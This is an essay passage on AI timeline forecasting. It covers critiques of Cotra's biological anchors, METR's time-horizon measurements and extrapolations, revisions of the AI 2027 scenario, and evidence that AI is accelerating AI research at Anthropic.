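In 2021, Yudkowsky objected in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that Cotra had repeated Moravec's mistake. He argued that a brain and a computer program use computation differently, so the amount one needs is a poor guide to the amount the other needs. The requirement for AI also depends on what researchers know, and a new idea could reduce it by an unpredictable amount. He noted that her median was about thirty years away, the same wait that Charles Platt had made fun of decades earlier.

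Holden Karnofsky, one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, replied that the anchors were more useful for setting limits than for picking a year. Cotra had asked what it would take to build such an AI with roughly the methods of 2020. New ideas could only make the date earlier, so her model gave a rough latest date. This defense is fair, but a reader who saw a median of 2052 would have taken it for a best guess.

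Scott Alexander gave a different defense in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022). He argued that human inventions are usually within a few powers of ten of their natural counterparts in efficiency, and that computing power drives AI progress fairly reliably. If both are true, the brain is some guide to how much computing power AI will need. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, a discussion that Yudkowsky started in late 2025, a researcher who defended the report called the evidence for the first claim "very small and fragile" and pointed out that it came from an eight-page document. He still considered the anchors the least bad method anyone had tried.

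### How the inputs turned out

Cotra was close on hardware and spending. Her assumptions implied that the largest training run of 2025 would use 4 × 10²⁶ operations. Outside estimates for training xAI's Grok 4, one of that year's largest runs, are around 5 × 10²⁶.

Algorithms improved much faster than she had assumed. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation needed to predict text with a given accuracy had halved about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. Changing the halving time alone to eight months in the simplified calculation moves the date for the middle network from 2041 to late 2030, and the date for the network with the quickest feedback from 2033 to 2026.

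*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from early 2026, credits Cotra with foreseeing the AI boom and the importance of scale, but finds a date in the 2050s no longer plausible. Yudkowsky was therefore right to distrust her date, and partly right about the reason, since new ideas did reduce the training compute required. But they did so at a fairly steady, measurable rate. Cotra's model had an input for that rate, and she gave it the wrong value.

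The researcher who defended the report in 2025 thought its main omission was that AI would speed up AI research before becoming transformative. Tom Davidson included this effect in an Open Philanthropy model published in early 2023 and got considerably earlier dates.

### METR's time horizon

Training compute does not show what the resulting AI can do. In 2025 METR published a way to track that directly, called the time horizon. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It does not measure how long the AI works, and AI is usually several times faster than people on the tasks it completes.

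METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the results. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. An AI then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which in its simplest form is

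chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and b measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

In March 2025 METR reported that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, from two seconds for GPT-2 to nearly an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and recalculated the figures. The table adds the result for Claude Opus 4.6, which METR published in February and corrected in March.

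| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 7 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The doubling time depends on which models one includes. With the new tasks, it is 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024.

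By the spring of 2026, the best models were too capable for METR's test to measure reliably. METR warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They added far longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

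### When AI will do a month's work

A month of full-time work is about 167 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, so reaching a month takes log₂(167 ÷ 12), or 3.8 doublings. If each doubling takes 131 days, the horizon reaches a month after 498 days, in June 2027.

An employer would probably want more than a 50% success rate. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports METR's original estimates for GPT-5 as task lengths of 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%, a ratio of about 5.5. If that ratio holds, an AI that completes month-long tasks 80% of the time needs a 50% horizon of 5.5 months, or 2.5 doublings beyond one month. On the same curve, completing them 99% of the time needs a 50% horizon of 281 months, or 8.1 doublings beyond one month.

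| Doubling time | 50% success | 80% success | 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | February 2028 | June 2029 | July 2032 |
| 131 days | June 2027 | May 2028 | May 2030 |
| 89 days | January 2027 | August 2027 | January 2029 |

The dates span five and a half years, and the starting point adds more uncertainty. With a doubling time of 131 days and a 50% success rate, the date would be the end of July 2026 if the true horizon in February 2026 was 66 hours, and November 2027 if it was 5.3 hours.

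This is the same arithmetic Moravec used, but the doubling time is shorter, so an error in the threshold moves the date less. If horizons double every 131 days, a threshold that is wrong by a factor of 1,000 moves the date by about three and a half years instead of 15.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that in January 2026 she extended the trend and predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. By early March she thought 24 hours was much too low and guessed more than 100 hours. Opus 4.6 had already solved 14 of METR's 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, though only four of them reliably.

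Cotra also asked whether a month-long task is really harder than a week-long one. An hour of debugging is hard to split among several people because each step depends on the last, but a team can divide a month-long project into parts. If most long projects are collections of shorter tasks, an AI that reliably does 80 hours of work might be able to handle projects of any length, with other copies managing the whole. She doubted that this would work completely, because dividing up a project well is itself a long task.

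### Doubts about the measurements

Long tasks take a lot of work to time. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its enlarged set, and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to include the uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could make every horizon wrong by a factor of 2.3. At 131 days per doubling, that would move a predicted date by about five months.

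Anyone who extrapolates the trend also assumes that doubling the length of a task is equally hard at every length. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that it isn't. For AI, tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the rapid growth after GPT-4 may therefore have come from easy doublings. This doesn't explain the later growth from one hour to twelve in the year to February 2026, when horizons doubled about every 96 days in the harder range.

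A bigger problem is that METR's tasks are unlike most jobs. They have clear instructions, and a computer can score them. METR accepts this and says an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate an eight-hour working day. It compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours without knowing the project. It has found that AI does worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but the horizons themselves were very different, and it expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several powers of ten.

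### *AI 2027*

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting nonprofit, published *AI 2027*. It is a scenario in which AI automates programming and then AI research during 2027, and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked at OpenAI.

When the scenario appeared, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031. Lifland explained online that Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 when they began and changed when the draft was nearly finished. Moving everything by a year would have been a lot of work, and the other authors found 2027 plausible and close to the most likely year. Lifland saw nothing wrong with using the most likely year if the authors said so, which they did, though far more people saw the title than the medians.

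The blogger titotal sharply criticized the model behind the dates. It assigned a 45% chance to time horizons growing faster than exponentially, even without AI speeding up research. In the simplest version of such growth, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes 131 days, infinitely many doublings fit into 131 ÷ 0.1 = 1,310 days, so the horizon becomes infinite in about three and a half years. Yudkowsky's 1996 series had the same form.

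Titotal complained of "very little empirical validation" and called the choice of curve arbitrary. Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed that the curve was fairly arbitrary, withdrew one of their arguments for it, and paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They still defended the general idea that doublings in task length should get easier at some point, because going from tasks of 100 years to tasks of 1,000 years is probably much easier than going from one day to ten. That seems reasonable, but nobody knows at what length this starts, and the model's predicted date depends heavily on it.

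| Date | Whose median | Milestone | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo | AGI | 2028 |
| April 2025 | Lifland | AGI | 2031 |
| Mid-2025 | Two versions of the revised model | Superhuman coder | 2029 and 2030 |
| Around January 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | 2028 |
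| November 2026 | All the forecasters | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

An automated coder exists when a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. A superhuman AI researcher exists when the company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The second milestone is harder, so the change during 2026 was larger than the difference in years.

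The first revisions made the dates later, and events in mid-2025 seemed to support the change. One reader of tdo's post noted that the scenario's steepest curve had an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of 2025, whereas GPT-5 had managed 25 minutes. ryan_greenblatt (2025) had thought there were good arguments for expecting a 50% horizon of eight hours by August, but concluded in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that progress had been only somewhat faster than before.

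In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They found that measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, and that most of the other predictions were on schedule. At that pace, the events the scenario places in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. By July they had raised the figure to about 75%, which puts the same events between about August 2027 and late 2028. Kurzweil also graded his own predictions, and the 65% result is less favorable than the marks he gave himself.

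In spring 2026, forecast dates began to move earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) used METR's new tasks and newer models. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The second change removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months. It was a judgment about where to set the threshold that no measurement could have confirmed.

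In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They added a method based on uplift, which is how much AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1.5 means programmers work 50% faster with AI. The method measures how long the amount above 1, here 0.5, takes to double, and extends that trend to the uplift an automated coder would provide. Uplift is closer than time horizon to what they want to predict, but someone still has to choose the level that corresponds to an automated coder.

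### Measuring the speed-up

Forecasters since Good have expected AI to speed up AI research, but until 2026 they had to assume by how much. From August to October of that year, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with access to internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

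The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores on the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure was only 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

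METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, writes that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck for the next year. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, so outsiders cannot fully verify the conclusion.

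The result surprised several specialists. Mowshowitz (*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. He adds that results from the public models alone could be read as a single jump followed by the old rate of progress. The acceleration became clear only when METR included unreleased Anthropic models.

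A small experiment found a gain of similar size between two generations of models. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster, and METR randomly assigned them to work with Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot used one well-defined task, so it provides little evidence about research that involves deciding what to work on.

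Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, combined METR's two estimates for Anthropic. If progress is about 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone speeds it up by a factor of about 1.7. They calculated that this speed-up was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although the scenario's measurable predictions as a whole had been coming true later than forecast. All of them now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development.

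### From tests to general ability

Like the 1990s hardware forecasts, these models combine a threshold, a trend that crosses it, and an assumption that the ability people care about will arrive at about the same time. The biggest improvement is in testing the trend. Moravec could check the price of computers every year, but he learned little about AI from it. METR can test a new model within weeks, and Kokotajlo had enough new results to revise his date twice in eight months.

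The threshold is still a matter of judgment, and forecasters have only begun to test the last assumption. In METR's November update, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

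*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR-style extrapolations with data from inside OpenAI and Google. One extrapolation put the best models' 80% horizon at 26.7 hours in September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for tasks its own staff had given to AI, which works out at about 12 minutes. The gap had widened since June.

The comparison probably overstates the weakness of the models. Some of the tasks that staff give to AI may be impossible, or too vague for anyone to complete. If 15% are like that, an AI must succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, and its 80% horizon will look very short. Naam discusses this objection and the possibility that Anthropic is far ahead of the other two companies. But even a tenfold correction would leave a 13-fold gap between the extrapolation and ordinary work. Closing that gap would take about 3.7 doublings,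 or roughly 16 months at 131 days each, if horizons for ordinary work grow as quickly as horizons on METR's tasks. Naam's data suggest that they grow more slowly.

The METR results and AI's progress in mathematics led some well-known people to change their minds in November. Earlier in the year, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. He gave the speed of progress in mathematics as a major reason for the change. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists many other people who changed their views.

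Mowshowitz also notes that many people remain skeptical of such early dates. One reason for doubt is that success in mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, may reveal little about other kinds of work. Patel's inference from mathematics will look sound if, by the end of 2028, AI is as good as the best researchers at choosing research questions, but a later date will look more reasonable if AI is still much better at answering such questions than at choosing them.
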